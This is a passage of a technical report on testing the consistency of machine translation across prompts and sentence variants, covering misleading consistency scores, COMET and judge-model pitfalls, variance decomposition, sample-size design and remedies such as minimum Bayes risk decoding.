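1. Rank a set of systems with several metrics at three sample sizes, each at least twice the last, such as 10, 20 and 50. Keep only the metrics whose rankings stay similar, as measured by a correlation above a chosen limit.
2. Use those metrics to rank the systems under consideration with ten samples or fewer, and pick the top ones.

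The researchers favor chrF++, COMET and COMET-Kiwi because these metrics gave the same rankings by average or by a random sample at every size. The evidence for the procedure therefore comes from averages and random samples, even though the Buckets Effect implies that the worst translation matters most. The researchers suggest that metrics chosen with one set of systems can be used to rank new systems, but they did not test this.

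The first step is an easy way to discard metrics that are too noisy for the number of samples a tester can collect. It can't identify which metrics measure quality, because a program that ranked systems by the average length of their translations might also pass. The tester would still have to compare the remaining metrics with human judgments in the language pair being tested.

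## When a consistency score misleads

A consistency score can be low when nothing is wrong (a false alarm) or high when the translations are bad (a miss). The table lists common causes, a sign of each, and a way to check for it.

| Cause | Effect | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct translations differ | False alarm | Low similarity but equal quality | Score each translation against its own source |
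| Extra text around a good translation | False alarm | Output much longer than the source | Remove the extra text and score again |
| The variant changed the meaning | False alarm | Several models change the same words | Have a person compare the two source sentences |
| The model repeats an error | Miss | High similarity but low quality | Read some of the pairs that the test did not flag |
| The metric ignores the fault | Miss | Two metrics disagree | Identify the output's language and add another metric |
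| One model is more accurate | Unfair comparison | Accuracy and consistency rise together | Compare pairs of equal correctness |
| The judge is unstable | Either | New scores for the same translations | Reword the judge's prompt and score again |

### Correct translations that differ

A model asked to translate "The doctor examined the child" and "The child was examined by the doctor" might write any of these German sentences. The last column shows how many words, out of six, differ from the first sentence.

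| German | Meaning | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Der Arzt hat das Kind untersucht. | The doctor examined the child. | 0 |
| Das Kind wurde vom Arzt untersucht. | The child was examined by the doctor. | 5 |
| Das Kind hat der Arzt untersucht. | The doctor examined the child (stressing "the child"). | 4 |
| Das Kind hat den Arzt untersucht. | The child examined the doctor. | 4 |

German articles show who does what, so *der Arzt* is the one examining even when the child comes first. Changing *der* to *den* reverses the roles.

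If a model translates the active sentence as in the first row and the passive as in the second, both translations are good, but five of the six words differ. The mistranslation in the last row differs from the first row in only four words. Any threshold loose enough to accept the correct passive would therefore also accept the mistranslation.

A tester can distinguish the first three rows from the last by asking "Who examined whom?" about each translation. If both translations in a pair are good, the tester can ignore their low similarity score.

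### When terms should vary

Vocabulary causes the same problem. "Reported speech" can be *parole rapportée* or *discours rapporté* in French, and the French version of one research paper uses both in a single sentence. *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (Dahan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied such cases in 32 papers and 10 talks on language technology, comparing human translations into French with those of four models of 8 to 22 billion parameters.

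For 34 percent of concepts in the papers, the human translations used more distinct French terms than the English text did, compared with 29 to 32 percent for the models. In the talks, the figure was 16 percent for the human translations and 30 to 35 percent for the models. How much variation is normal therefore depends on the kind of text.

One consistency measure is the share of a term's translations that match its first translation in the document. The human translations of the papers scored 86.7 out of 100, below three of the four models. Some of the variation that lowered this score was necessary. In one paper, "pitch" occurs 14 times and needs either *hauteur* or *mélodique*, depending on the context.

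Dahan and colleagues then added glossary terms to the prompts. In the papers, the models used the glossary's translation 85 to 89 percent of the time, up from 78 to 80 percent, and their consistency scores rose too. But all four models scored lower on a measure of whether the French keeps relations between terms, such as using a short form where the English does. The researchers conclude that the glossary suppressed valid variation. The evidence is mixed, because in the talks this measure fell for two models and rose for the other two.

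Sometimes a translation must use one fixed term, and Dahan and colleagues mention trademarks, safety and usability as reasons. If a manual calls one valve by two names, a technician may look for two valves. A tester can list these fixed terms in advance and require an exact match only for them.

For other terms, Dahan and colleagues suggest penalizing variation in the translation only if it doesn't reflect variation in the source. They acknowledge that this rule would still penalize the two translations of "pitch", because the English has only one form. Someone therefore has to judge the meaning.

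### Text around the translation

Extra text can lower the score of a good translation. Schmidtová and colleagues found that it explained most of the drop in scores when prompts were misspelled. Extra text can also change how models rank. Briakou, Liu and colleagues (*On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, 2024) used Gemini 1.5 Pro to find refusals, alternative translations and commentary in the WMT 2024 outputs of eight general-purpose models, all now old, across eight languages.

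They then removed every source passage that had led any model to respond in one of these ways, less than 13 percent of the passages. Before the removal, Gemini 1.5 Pro was in the top group on an automatic metric for two of the eight languages. Afterward, it was in the top group for six.

Human scoring had the same problem. Gemini's error score for German fell from 2.20 to 1.36 (lower is better), while GPT-4's score stayed at about 1.6 because it added almost no extra text. The annotators had no clear rule for such text and marked it as an addition, an omission or a failure to translate, with penalties from 5 to 25 points.

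Most of the commentary consisted of alternative translations, usually for short passages with little context. Someone who asks for the German for "light" may be glad to get both *leicht* ("not heavy") and *hell* ("bright"). Briakou and colleagues found that telling the model to output only the translation works quite well. Removing the affected passages is another quick check, but it also removes refusals. Users would regard refusals as failures, so a tester should count them separately.

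### Variants that change the meaning

A program that rearranges words could turn "Only the doctor examined the child" into "The doctor examined only the child". A good translator would write *Nur der Arzt hat das Kind untersucht* for the first and *Der Arzt hat nur das Kind untersucht* for the second, and the test would wrongly count the difference as an inconsistency.

If several unrelated models all move the same word, the variant is probably the cause. But different models can share a weakness, as all three did on the two hardest passages of Galen, so a person should compare the two source sentences, preferably before seeing any translations.

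### Errors that repeat

If a model translates both the active and the passive sentence as *Das Kind hat den Arzt untersucht* ("The child examined the doctor"), every similarity measure gives the pair a perfect score. The test doesn't flag the pair, so nobody reads it. Translating back into English may not expose the error either, since the model can reverse its mistake.

The tester therefore has to read a random sample of the pairs the test did not flag. If 6 of 100 sampled pairs contain the same error twice, the test is missing such errors in about 6 percent of unflagged pairs. If none do, the true share is very likely below 3 percent.

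### Faults that COMET misses

Quality scores also have flaws. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) took one online system's translations of the same English text into several languages and scored them as if they were in a different language. They also scored empty lines and unrelated sentences in the right language. The version of COMET they used gives scores from about 0 to 1.

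| Requested language | Right language | Closely related language | Chinese | Unrelated sentence | Empty line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.853 | 0.797 (Ukrainian) | 0.536 | 0.463 | 0.316 |
| Ukrainian | 0.832 | 0.807 (Russian) | 0.540 | 0.472 | 0.329 |

Suppose one prompt makes a model answer in Russian when the user asked for Ukrainian. Even if this happened on every sentence, the average score would fall by only 0.025. If it happened on one sentence in ten, the average would fall by 0.0025, which a tester would probably ignore. Versions of COMET that don't use a reference can't detect which language the user requested.

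Empty output can also score too well. For English to Chinese, 6 of the system's 2,075 real translations scored lower than an empty line would have. Zouhar and colleagues recommend using a program to identify the language of each output, scoring empty or wrong-language outputs as zero, and checking the results with BLEU or chrF.

Scoring software can change a score even when the translations stay the same. An outdated version of the COMET program gave one set of Chinese translations 0.911, while a newer version gave them 0.862. For German, the newer version gave the higher score. Running the metric with less precise numbers to save time raised the scores for a set of Chinese translations from 0.842 to 0.881, but reduced how often the metric matched human judgments of which of two systems was better from 93 percent to 61 percent. A tester who scores two variants with different software could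 mistake these differences for an effect of the prompt.

COMET scores aren't comparable across language pairs. The metric is trained on human ratings, whose averages range from 0.51 for German-to-Czech translations to 0.91 for Hindi-to-Bengali ones. When Zouhar and colleagues trained it without the lowest quarter of the English-to-Chinese ratings, its average score for one set of Chinese translations rose from 0.770 to 0.789. Without the highest quarter, the average fell to 0.751. If scores vary more in one language than in another, the metric's training data may be the cause.

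### Separating consistency from accuracy

Because a perfectly accurate model is also perfectly consistent, anything that makes a model more accurate tends to make it more consistent. If a new prompt improves both, the overall scores don't show whether it made the model more consistent in any way other than by correcting mistakes.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, developed a way to separate the two. They asked models factual questions in up to 13 languages and checked whether the answers agreed across languages, but the calculation works equally well for two prompts. It has four steps:

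1. Sort the pairs of answers into three groups: both right, one right and both wrong.
2. For the old method, find the share of pairs in each group that agree.
3. Apply those shares to the new method's mix of groups to get its expected consistency.
4. Compare this with the new method's actual consistency.

As a formula:

expected consistency = Σ P_old(agree | s) × P_new(s)

Here s is the group, P_old(agree | s) is the share of pairs in that group that agreed under the old method, and P_new(s) is the share of the new method's pairs that are in that group. The numbers below are invented.

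| Group | Pairs that agree, old | Share of pairs, old | Share of pairs, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 98% | 40% | 60% |
| One right | 5% | 30% | 20% |
| Both wrong | 25% | 30% | 20% |

The old method's consistency is 48.2 percent. If the new method changed only accuracy, its consistency would be 0.98 × 60 + 0.05 × 20 + 0.25 × 20 = 64.8 percent. If its measured consistency is 70 percent, about 5 points of the improvement don't come from accuracy.

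In the study, consistency was 49.8 percent when the model answered directly and 74.1 percent when it worked through each question in several languages and combined the answers. The improvement in accuracy alone would be expected to raise consistency to 68.1 percent, so it explains about three quarters of the gain and leaves 6 points unexplained. Diskind and colleagues confirmed this difference with a test that compares the methods within each group. They also used a statistical model to estimate that, at equal correctness, the odds of agreement were about 2.4 times as high with the new method.

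These 6 points of extra agreement may not be an improvement. They probably come largely from pairs in which both answers are wrong, because two right answers to a factual question nearly always agree and a right answer rarely agrees with a wrong one. That would mean the model repeats the same mistake more often. Diskind and colleagues value consistency because it makes a model predictable, but a user who gets the same wrong answer twice may be more likely to believe it.

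They did not test translation. A tester would first have to decide which translations count as right, for example those in which a reader finds no major error. Using three grades instead of two would give six groups instead of three.

The tester also has to define agreement. If translations agree when they have the same meaning, nearly all pairs of good translations will agree, and the comparison will mostly show whether bad translations fail in the same way. If they agree when their wording is similar, the pairs of good translations will show how much the model rephrases even when its translations are good, which is more useful to someone whose software needs stable text.

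A strong model may produce too few errors for the comparison. If 95 percent of its translations are good under each of two prompts and the failures are independent, it will translate only about one of 500 source sentences badly under both. The tester would need harder sentences or a much larger sample. Long sentences also tend to lead to more errors and more rephrasing, so it makes sense to compare sentences of similar length. And one sentence translated under five prompts gives ten pairs, which a statistical test shouldn't treat as independent.

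### How rigid scoring exaggerates instability

Some of the instability that researchers have attributed to models comes from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks of questions and math problems, using 12 prompt templates for each. It compared the rigid scoring methods common in earlier research with a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the correct answer and the tested model's response.

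For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method scored the option to which the model gave the highest probability, not the answer it wrote. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under this method ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005.

Rankings of the models became more stable too. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates.

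| Benchmark | Models ranked | Rigid scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made no difference on MATH because its scoring program already recognized equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. So the problem is scoring that rejects correct answers written in an unexpected form, and a judge model is only one way to fix it.

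Hua and colleagues conclude that scoring methods may account for more of the apparent sensitivity to prompts than the models do. Their human check suggests a weaker conclusion. People graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27 percent of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest set of questions, this share was 48 percent. Better scoring made the averages much steadier, but many individual answers still changed, as in the study by Faghih and colleagues.

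### Judges that change their verdicts

Judge models, which testers use to measure consistency, can themselves give different verdicts when their prompts are reworded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five models judging tasks on 12 datasets, none of them about translation. They wrote four paraphrases of each judge prompt and measured agreement between the verdicts, mainly with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

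When the same prompt was run five times, the judge models' kappa was 0.89. With paraphrased prompts, it averaged about 0.40 across individual tasks, and the researchers' own summary gives an even lower figure of 0.24. Some paraphrases may have changed the task slightly. One prompt asks whether a response is understandable, and another whether it is clear and easy to comprehend, which is arguably a higher standard. But human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases still reached 0.80.

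Agreement varied by task, averaging 0.69 when the judge checked whether a passage supported an answer, 0.47 when it compared an answer with the correct one, and 0.28 for open-ended responses.

Rewording the judge's prompt could also change how the models ranked. In one question-answering test, 43.3 percent of the models' positions changed between prompts, while in one dialogue test none did. With only four models and 100 examples per task, a few changed verdicts could reorder models with similar scores.

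Subasic and colleagues recommend using five judge prompts and keeping a verdict only if more than half of them agree. These verdicts correlated with human ratings at 0.55 to 0.63 on three datasets, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for a simple average of the five scores. But on tasks with a rating scale, only 59 percent of cases had a majority, and the others were probably harder to judge. When the researchers averaged the scores for cases without a majority, this combined method beat a simple average on only one of the three datasets. A simple average is therefore a reasonable choice, and it gives every translation a score.

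Language makes the problem worse. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) tested four open judge models with nine prompting strategies in 27 languages, on tasks including translation. In most tests, the judges rated human-written texts, so low scores usually indicated a problem with the judge.

Writing the judge's prompt in the language of the text instead of English raised Gemma 3's average rating by 0.83 points on a five-point scale and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's ratings fell by 2.16 points, while Gemma's rose with the same prompts. Native speakers had checked the prompts in only some of the languages, so poor wording may explain part of these changes. The choice of judge still matters a great deal, because the same Yoruba prompts moved the two models' ratings in opposite directions.

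For translations in English, French, German and Spanish, the judges agreed moderately on which strategies led to higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.46. For 18 languages with little training data, they hardly agreed at all, with a correlation of 0.04. A strategy that works with one judge may therefore fail with another in the languages where reference translations are hardest to find.

Steady ratings can also be inaccurate. On translations into and from African languages, the correlation between the judges' ratings and human ratings was only 0.22 to 0.46.

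### Judging translations

Newer models can judge translations well in widely used languages, but their judgments still depend on the prompt. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations, then asked models to find the same errors. GPT-5.2's F1 score ranged from 27.0 to 39.3 out of 100 depending on the instructions. The instructions differed in content as well as wording, so this range doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing.

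How often the judge picked the better of two translations varied less, from 55 to 63 percent. But the instructions that were best for finding errors were second worst for this task, at 56.7 percent. A tester should therefore choose a judge prompt for the task it will perform.

Adding two carefully chosen examples of marked translations raised the highest F1 from 39.3 to 44.8. Combining the reports of three newer models raised it to 52.1, while one expert's marks scored only 45.5 against another's. Experts disagree about where the errors are, so a changed verdict on one sentence doesn't always mean the judge has made a mistake.

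Popov and colleagues also compared judging translations one at a time with judging two together. Seeing both raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy at picking the better one from 68.0 to 73.3 percent, but the model found fewer errors. Judging in pairs suits a tester who wants to know which prompt gives better translations, while judging separately is safer for finding an error that both translations share.

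The studies of rigid scoring and unstable judges are compatible because they tested judges under different conditions. Hua and colleagues kept the judge's prompt fixed, gave the judge the correct answer and looked mainly at averages, while Subasic and colleagues reworded the judge's prompt and looked at individual verdicts. Translation is harder to judge than the questions Hua and colleagues used, because no single reference translation covers every correct answer.

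Rigid scoring is therefore likely to exaggerate instability in translation too. A drop in BLEU when the prompt changes is weak evidence of worse translations unless a judge or a reader confirms it. If the judge's prompt stays the same for every variant, any general strictness or leniency affects them all and mostly cancels out when the tester compares averages.

Verdicts on single sentences can still be unreliable. Suppose a judge rates a sentence's translation 5 under one translation prompt and 3 under another. If the judge's rating of an unchanged translation also moves by two points when the tester rewords the judge's prompt, the difference is weak evidence that the translation model is inconsistent. In languages such as Yoruba, where the judges' ratings shifted most, someone who reads the language has to check the result.

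## Planning a test and acting on the result

A complete test varies the prompt and the source sentence together, because a model may cope with either change alone and fail when both occur at once. The work has six steps:

1. Write down who will use the translations, what for, and who will write the prompts.
2. Choose prompts and sentence variants that shouldn't affect quality, and have people check them.
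3. Translate every version of every sentence under every prompt, and repeat at least some of the runs.
4. Score each translation for quality, and compare translations of the same sentence with each other.
5. Read the lowest-scoring translations and a random sample of the rest.
6. Report the result for each combination of prompt and sentence type, with its uncertainty.

For the second step, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, recommends deciding what to ask for before varying the prompt's wording. Two experts should then confirm that the wordings are equivalent. But near-identical wordings make a model look more stable than it is.

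The source sentences have to be hard enough for differences to appear. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a translation model from the company Cohere, says the best systems have mostly "solved" an older test set, WMT24++, and that the WMT26 set is much harder. It also reports that older neural metrics no longer track human ratings well, so the model's developers had GPT-5.6 Sol judge accuracy and fluency separately.

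### Two prompts and two sentence structures

Suppose a tester takes 200 active sentences, rewrites each in the passive, and has a model translate both versions under two prompts. The scores below are invented.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Cost of switching to prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active sentences | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Passive sentences | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.24 |

The problem isn't visible in the average, which is 0.80. A tester who compared the prompts only on active sentences would find a difference of 0.04 and might reasonably let users choose either prompt. Comparing the two structures only under prompt 1 would show a difference of 0.06.

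Both of these tests together would still miss the problem. If the two drops in score added up, passives under prompt 2 would score 0.90 − 0.04 − 0.06 = 0.80, but they score 0.60. Statisticians call the extra drop of 0.20 an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one change depends on the other.

*Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) shows an interaction between prompt language and answer language, though it measured the length of answers, not translations. English answers were about 224 words longer than Norwegian ones when the prompt was in English, but about 76 words shorter when it was in Norwegian. The average effect, 74 words longer, is wrong for both kinds of prompt.

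No published study seems to have combined reworded prompts with different structures of the same sentences in translation between human languages. Nobody knows, then, how common interactions like the invented one are. Several studies come close:

- *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation* combined three kinds of prompt with 14 grammatical phenomena. But the prompts differed in the information they supplied (a dictionary alone, or with grammar rules or translated examples), and the languages were enciphered French and Latin.
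- Gu (2025), in *Linguistically informed ChatGPT prompts to enhance Japanese-Chinese machine translation*, had a 2023 version of ChatGPT translate five Japanese sentences with long descriptions in front of a noun. The average score was 3.2 out of 5 with a plain request and 4.6 with a chain of three prompts. The chain made the model split each sentence in two before translating it, so the prompt and the structure changed together.
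- *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) reports that its models were very sensitive to the phrasing of the prompt, but it used one fixed format.

Someone could run such a study through the WMT test suites by submitting the same sentence several times with different prompts. They would receive translations from all the participating systems. WMT26 allowed each contributor a million tokens, which is plenty for 200 sentences in two forms under six prompts.

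### Splitting the variation by cause

With more than a few prompts and sentences, a table of averages becomes hard to read, and a tester may want to know how much each cause contributes. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, divide the variation in a model's answers into three shares that add up to 1:

- *intent sensitivity*, the variation between requests that ask for different things
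- *articulation sensitivity*, the variation between wordings of the same request
- *model uncertainty*, the variation between repeated answers to the same wording

One study used 24 estimation tasks on subjects such as travel and personal finance, with 12 sets of values for each. It paraphrased each task ten times by translating it through a chain of languages and back into English. Five Llama and Gemma models then gave 25 answers to each prompt. In the two smallest models, differences in intent explained only about 20 percent of the variation, and most of the rest came from repeated answers to the same prompt. In the three larger models, intent explained about 50 percent. The larger models were also more sensitive to wording, so a bigger model isn't automatically more consistent.

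To use this method for translation quality, a tester can replace intent with the source sentence. Kunievsky and Evans want intent to explain most of the variation, because different questions deserve different answers. In translation, however, if the source sentence explains a large share of the variation, that only means some sentences are harder to translate than others.

Their articulation share also combines two things that a translation tester should separate: the prompt's overall effect and its interaction with the sentence. A *mixed model*, a standard statistical method, can estimate them separately:

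score = overall average + sentence + prompt + combination of the two + sampling

We can split the variance in the two-by-two example by hand, with sentence structure replacing individual sentences as a factor and no sampling noise. Actives average 0.88 and passives 0.72, each 0.08 from the overall average of 0.80, so structure contributes 0.08² = 0.0064. The prompts average 0.87 and 0.73, each 0.07 from the overall average, so they contribute 0.07² = 0.0049. Adding these two effects to the overall average still misses each score by 0.05, so the combination of structure and prompt contributes 0.05² = 0.0025.

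| Cause | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence structure | 0.0064 | 46% |
| Prompt | 0.0049 | 36% |
| Combination | 0.0025 | 18% |

The combination has the smallest share, but without it passives under prompt 2 would score 0.65 instead of 0.60, and changing the prompt would lower the scores of both structures by 0.14. A tester who saw only the shares would not know which sentences to worry about. The shares also depend on the test set. Adding some very difficult sentences would reduce the prompt's share even if changing the prompt lowered scores by as much as before, so it is better to report the effects in points as well.

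A test needs repeated runs to distinguish the effect of combining a particular prompt and sentence structure from random variation in sampling. If a passive sentence scores badly once under prompt 2, the cause could be that combination or chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use judge models, makes this point about single-run designs and uses three runs.

Tests with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between questions and between repeated answers to the same question. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of 2026 guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which models averaged about 83 percent. On problems about simple tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question but did better on some questions than others. On problems about logical validity, their repeated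 answers to the same question were less consistent. For translation, the first pattern would call for finding the difficult sentences, and the second for repeating runs or choosing among several outputs.

### How many prompts and sentences

More sentences make an average more precise, but only up to a point. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows why. Reduced to the four causes above, his formula for the uncertainty of an average is:

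variance of the average = S/N + P/K + C/(N × K) + R/(N × K × r)

S is the variance due to the sentence, P to the prompt, C to the combination of the two, and R to sampling. N is the number of sentences, K the number of prompts and r the number of runs. A tester can reduce the prompt's contribution to the overall variance only by adding prompts, not sentences.

Suppose the standard deviations are 0.10 for sentences, 0.03 for prompts, and 0.05 each for the sentence-prompt combination and sampling. A tester who can run 3,000 translations could divide them among sentences, prompts, and repeated samples in different ways. The *standard error* is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one.

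| Sentences | Prompts | Runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 3 | 0.030 |
| 500 | 6 | 1 | 0.013 |
| 300 | 10 | 1 | 0.011 |
| 100 | 10 | 3 | 0.014 |

A tester who ignored the choice of prompt would get a standard error of 0.002 for the first row, about a fourteenth of the true figure. Messing found the same kind of mistake in real data, where the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than the corrected ones.

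These figures apply when the tester wants to make a claim about prompts in general. If a company will only ever use one prompt, the choice of prompt adds no error, and testing 3,000 sentences with that prompt would be the best use of the money.

The best division also depends on where the variation lies, which differs by task. In a safety benchmark, Messing traced 73 percent of the variance in the overall result to the choice of judge model and its interactions, and less than 0.5 percent to prompt wording alone. In a multiple-choice test with no judge, the questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance and everything involving prompts for 2.7 percent. A small pilot can show which case a translation test resembles. On the safety benchmark, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. A much larger design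 cost 120 times as much and cut it by only another 5 percent.

Kishore suggests using six to ten prompts. In his simulated data, four prompts gave an estimated prompt variance of 0.053, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.016 to 0.996. With four prompts, a tester can therefore show that wording matters but can estimate how much only very roughly. Kishore also found that repeating one prompt and judge five times raised a reliability coefficient from 0.74 to only 0.78, while four ratings spread over two prompts and two judges raised it to 0.88. A tester needs enough repeats to estimate the noise, but beyond that, new prompts or judges are usually more useful than further repeats.

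### Uncertainty when variants share a sentence

Testing 200 sentences in two structures, with six prompts and three runs, produces 7,200 translations from only 200 independent sentences. If a sentence contains a rare term, all 36 of its translations may score lower. A formula that treats the 7,200 scores as independent will usually give too narrow a confidence interval for the average.

One solution is to reduce each sentence to a single number before calculating anything else. To measure the interaction between two prompts and two structures, the tester computes this for each sentence:

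d = (passive, prompt 1 − passive, prompt 2) − (active, prompt 1 − active, prompt 2)

In the example, the average of d is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. If its standard deviation across the 200 sentences is 0.30, the standard error is 0.30/√200 = 0.021, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.16 to 0.24. By the same calculation, a margin of 0.05 on either side requires about 140 sentences, and a margin of 0.02 requires about 860.

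For measures that don't reduce to one number per sentence, such as the lowest average across prompts, the tester can use a *bootstrap*. A program draws 200 sentences at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping all the translations of each sentence together, then recalculates the measure. It repeats the draw and the calculation a thousand times or more. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the results.

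Both intervals account for how the results could vary with a different choice of sentences, but they apply only to the prompts in the test. Generalizing to other prompts requires the mixed model or a separate test with new prompts.

### What to report

The main result should be the score for each combination, as in the two-by-two table, followed by the worst case and the intervals. Someone who wants to check or repeat the test also needs:

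- the intended use, and the changes that the tester decided should make no difference
- every prompt and source variant in full, and how people checked them
- the model's exact version, the dates of the runs, the temperature and the number of repeats
- the metric's version, or the judge model and its prompt
- separate counts of refusals, empty outputs and answers in the wrong language
- examples of the worst translations, with a reader's explanation of what went wrong

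The list of prompts should include the ones the tester tried and dropped. Messing cites a study of text labeling in which choosing the model and prompt to suit a conclusion could reverse 68 percent of the statistically significant effects. A translation company that tried ten prompts and published only the best result could unintentionally mislead its customers in the same way.

Kishore advises keeping the raw outputs because companies update their models without notice. A tester who has the old translations can tell whether a score changed because of the model or because of the scoring.

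### How the use changes the decision

The same four scores can justify different decisions.

A fixed pipeline is a program that sends every text to the model with the same prompt. Its owner can choose prompt 1 and ignore the 0.60. Passives still score 0.06 lower than actives, so the owner should spend the rest of the budget testing more kinds of sentence. The owner should repeat the test when the model changes.

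The operator of a **public chatbot** can't control how users write. Suppose half of them use prompts like prompt 2, and one sentence in five is passive. One translation in ten then comes from the combination that scores 0.60, even though the average of 0.85 looks acceptable. The operator could set a minimum score for every combination that users often produce. If the chatbot can recognize a translation request, it could also put the user's text into a tested template, as long as it keeps any instructions about style.

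For **a high-stakes document**, such as a hospital's discharge instructions, a count of serious errors is more useful than an average. Even if readers find none in 200 independent translations, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5 percent. Prompt 2 is clearly unsuitable here, and the 0.90 for active sentences under prompt 1 doesn't show that prompt 1 is safe. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* advises against relying on automatic translation alone for high-stakes decisions, so someone who reads both languages should check each document.

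### Fixing a tested prompt for each model

The easiest remedy is to find a good prompt and keep using it. Schmidtová and colleagues suggest that users look for one that suits their model, preferably a short one. A prompt from published research may still be a poor choice. *TransClean* (2026), a benchmark for removing stray text from translations, tested three templates with 12 models in 22 language pairs. The template from earlier research generally led to more stray text or wrong-language output than the two new ones.

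Testers have to run a new search for each model, and probably for each major update. The search should include passives and other difficult sentence structures.

### Choosing among several translations

A system can also produce several translations and keep the one most similar to the others on average. This method, a form of *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, removes occasional failures. If only one of ten candidates leaves out the "not" in "did not examine", the method will probably keep one of the other nine. But it will probably also keep an error that most candidates share.

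The source of the candidates therefore matters. Ten samples from prompt 2 may all contain the errors on passives that prompt tends to produce, while candidates from several prompts are less likely to share the same errors. No one seems to have tested this idea on syntactic variants.

Wu and colleagues select translations by quality instead of similarity. They ask a model to refine its translation repeatedly, then have judge models compare the candidates in pairs and vote. On the previous year's test data, voting clearly beat picking the candidate with the highest individual score. This result shows that comparing candidates can improve quality, but not that translations vary less when the prompt or sentence changes.

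Both methods take more computation than a single translation. Producing ten candidates takes ten translations, and comparing every pair adds 45 comparisons. A similarity metric needs little computation for these comparisons, but judge models may need more than the translations themselves. For a chatbot, the delay may also matter.

### Training for stability

Developers who can train a model have a third option, which is to train it partly on another model's translations. Hsu, Currey and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Pseudo-Label Training and Model Inertia in Neural Machine Translation*, using dedicated translation systems rather than language models. They trained a "teacher" model on ordinary bilingual data, used it to translate more source sentences, and then trained a new model on a mixture of the original data and the teacher's translations. This made the new model more likely to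 keep the same output when the input or the training changed slightly, a tendency the researchers call *model inertia*.

They misspelled about one word in ten and measured output consistency with BLEU, which is scored out of 100. They measured quality stability with the neural metric BLEURT, subtracting the score for the clean text from the score for the misspelled text, so a figure closer to zero is better.

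| Direction | Consistency, before | Consistency, after | Change in quality, before | Change in quality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 73.1 | 76.5 | −0.68 | −0.80 |
| English to Russian | 64.9 | 70.2 | −0.89 | −0.90 |
| English to Japanese | 59.3 | 64.5 | −0.84 | −0.96 |
| German to English | 76.9 | 80.0 | −1.25 | −1.30 |
| Russian to English | 84.2 | 87.6 | −0.44 | −0.39 |

Consistency rose in all five translation directions, but misspellings reduced quality slightly more than before in four of them. Quality on clean text improved a little, so the training was still worthwhile. The results contradict the close link that Niu and colleagues found between consistency and quality loss.

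The difference shows in one of the paper's examples, a sentence about people who "aree guven a drug" in a trial. The original model turned the misspelled "guven" into an invented word, *Guven*, but correctly translated "drug" as *Medikament*. The retrained model produced a smooth German sentence despite the misspelling, but it translated "drug" as *Droge*, which suggests a narcotic.

The study also measured how stable translations are when developers retrain a model. With the ordinary method, about 80 percent of translations changed when only the random starting values differed. This is another reason to repeat a test after an update, even if average quality stays the same.

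Later work trains language models directly for consistency, though mostly on answering questions. In *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) train a model to rank possible answers to a question similarly in different languages, with a penalty that keeps it close to the original model. The training used no human-written answers. On a multilingual version of MMLU, it raised the consistency of five models by 2.7 to 10.6 points and made none of them less accurate. One of the models, Aya Expanse, became 5.3 points more consistent but only 0.5 points more accurate, so more correct answers probably don't explain the whole gain in consistency.

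Choi's training on paraphrased questions, by contrast, made Llama more consistent on math but less accurate. Training for consistency can therefore help or harm quality, so a developer has to measure both consistency and quality on sentences outside the training data. This training also requires access to the model's parameters, suitable data and computing time, which rules it out for most people who use a commercial model. For translation, developers could train on pairs of prompts or syntactic variants, but they would have to allow good translations to differ in wording.
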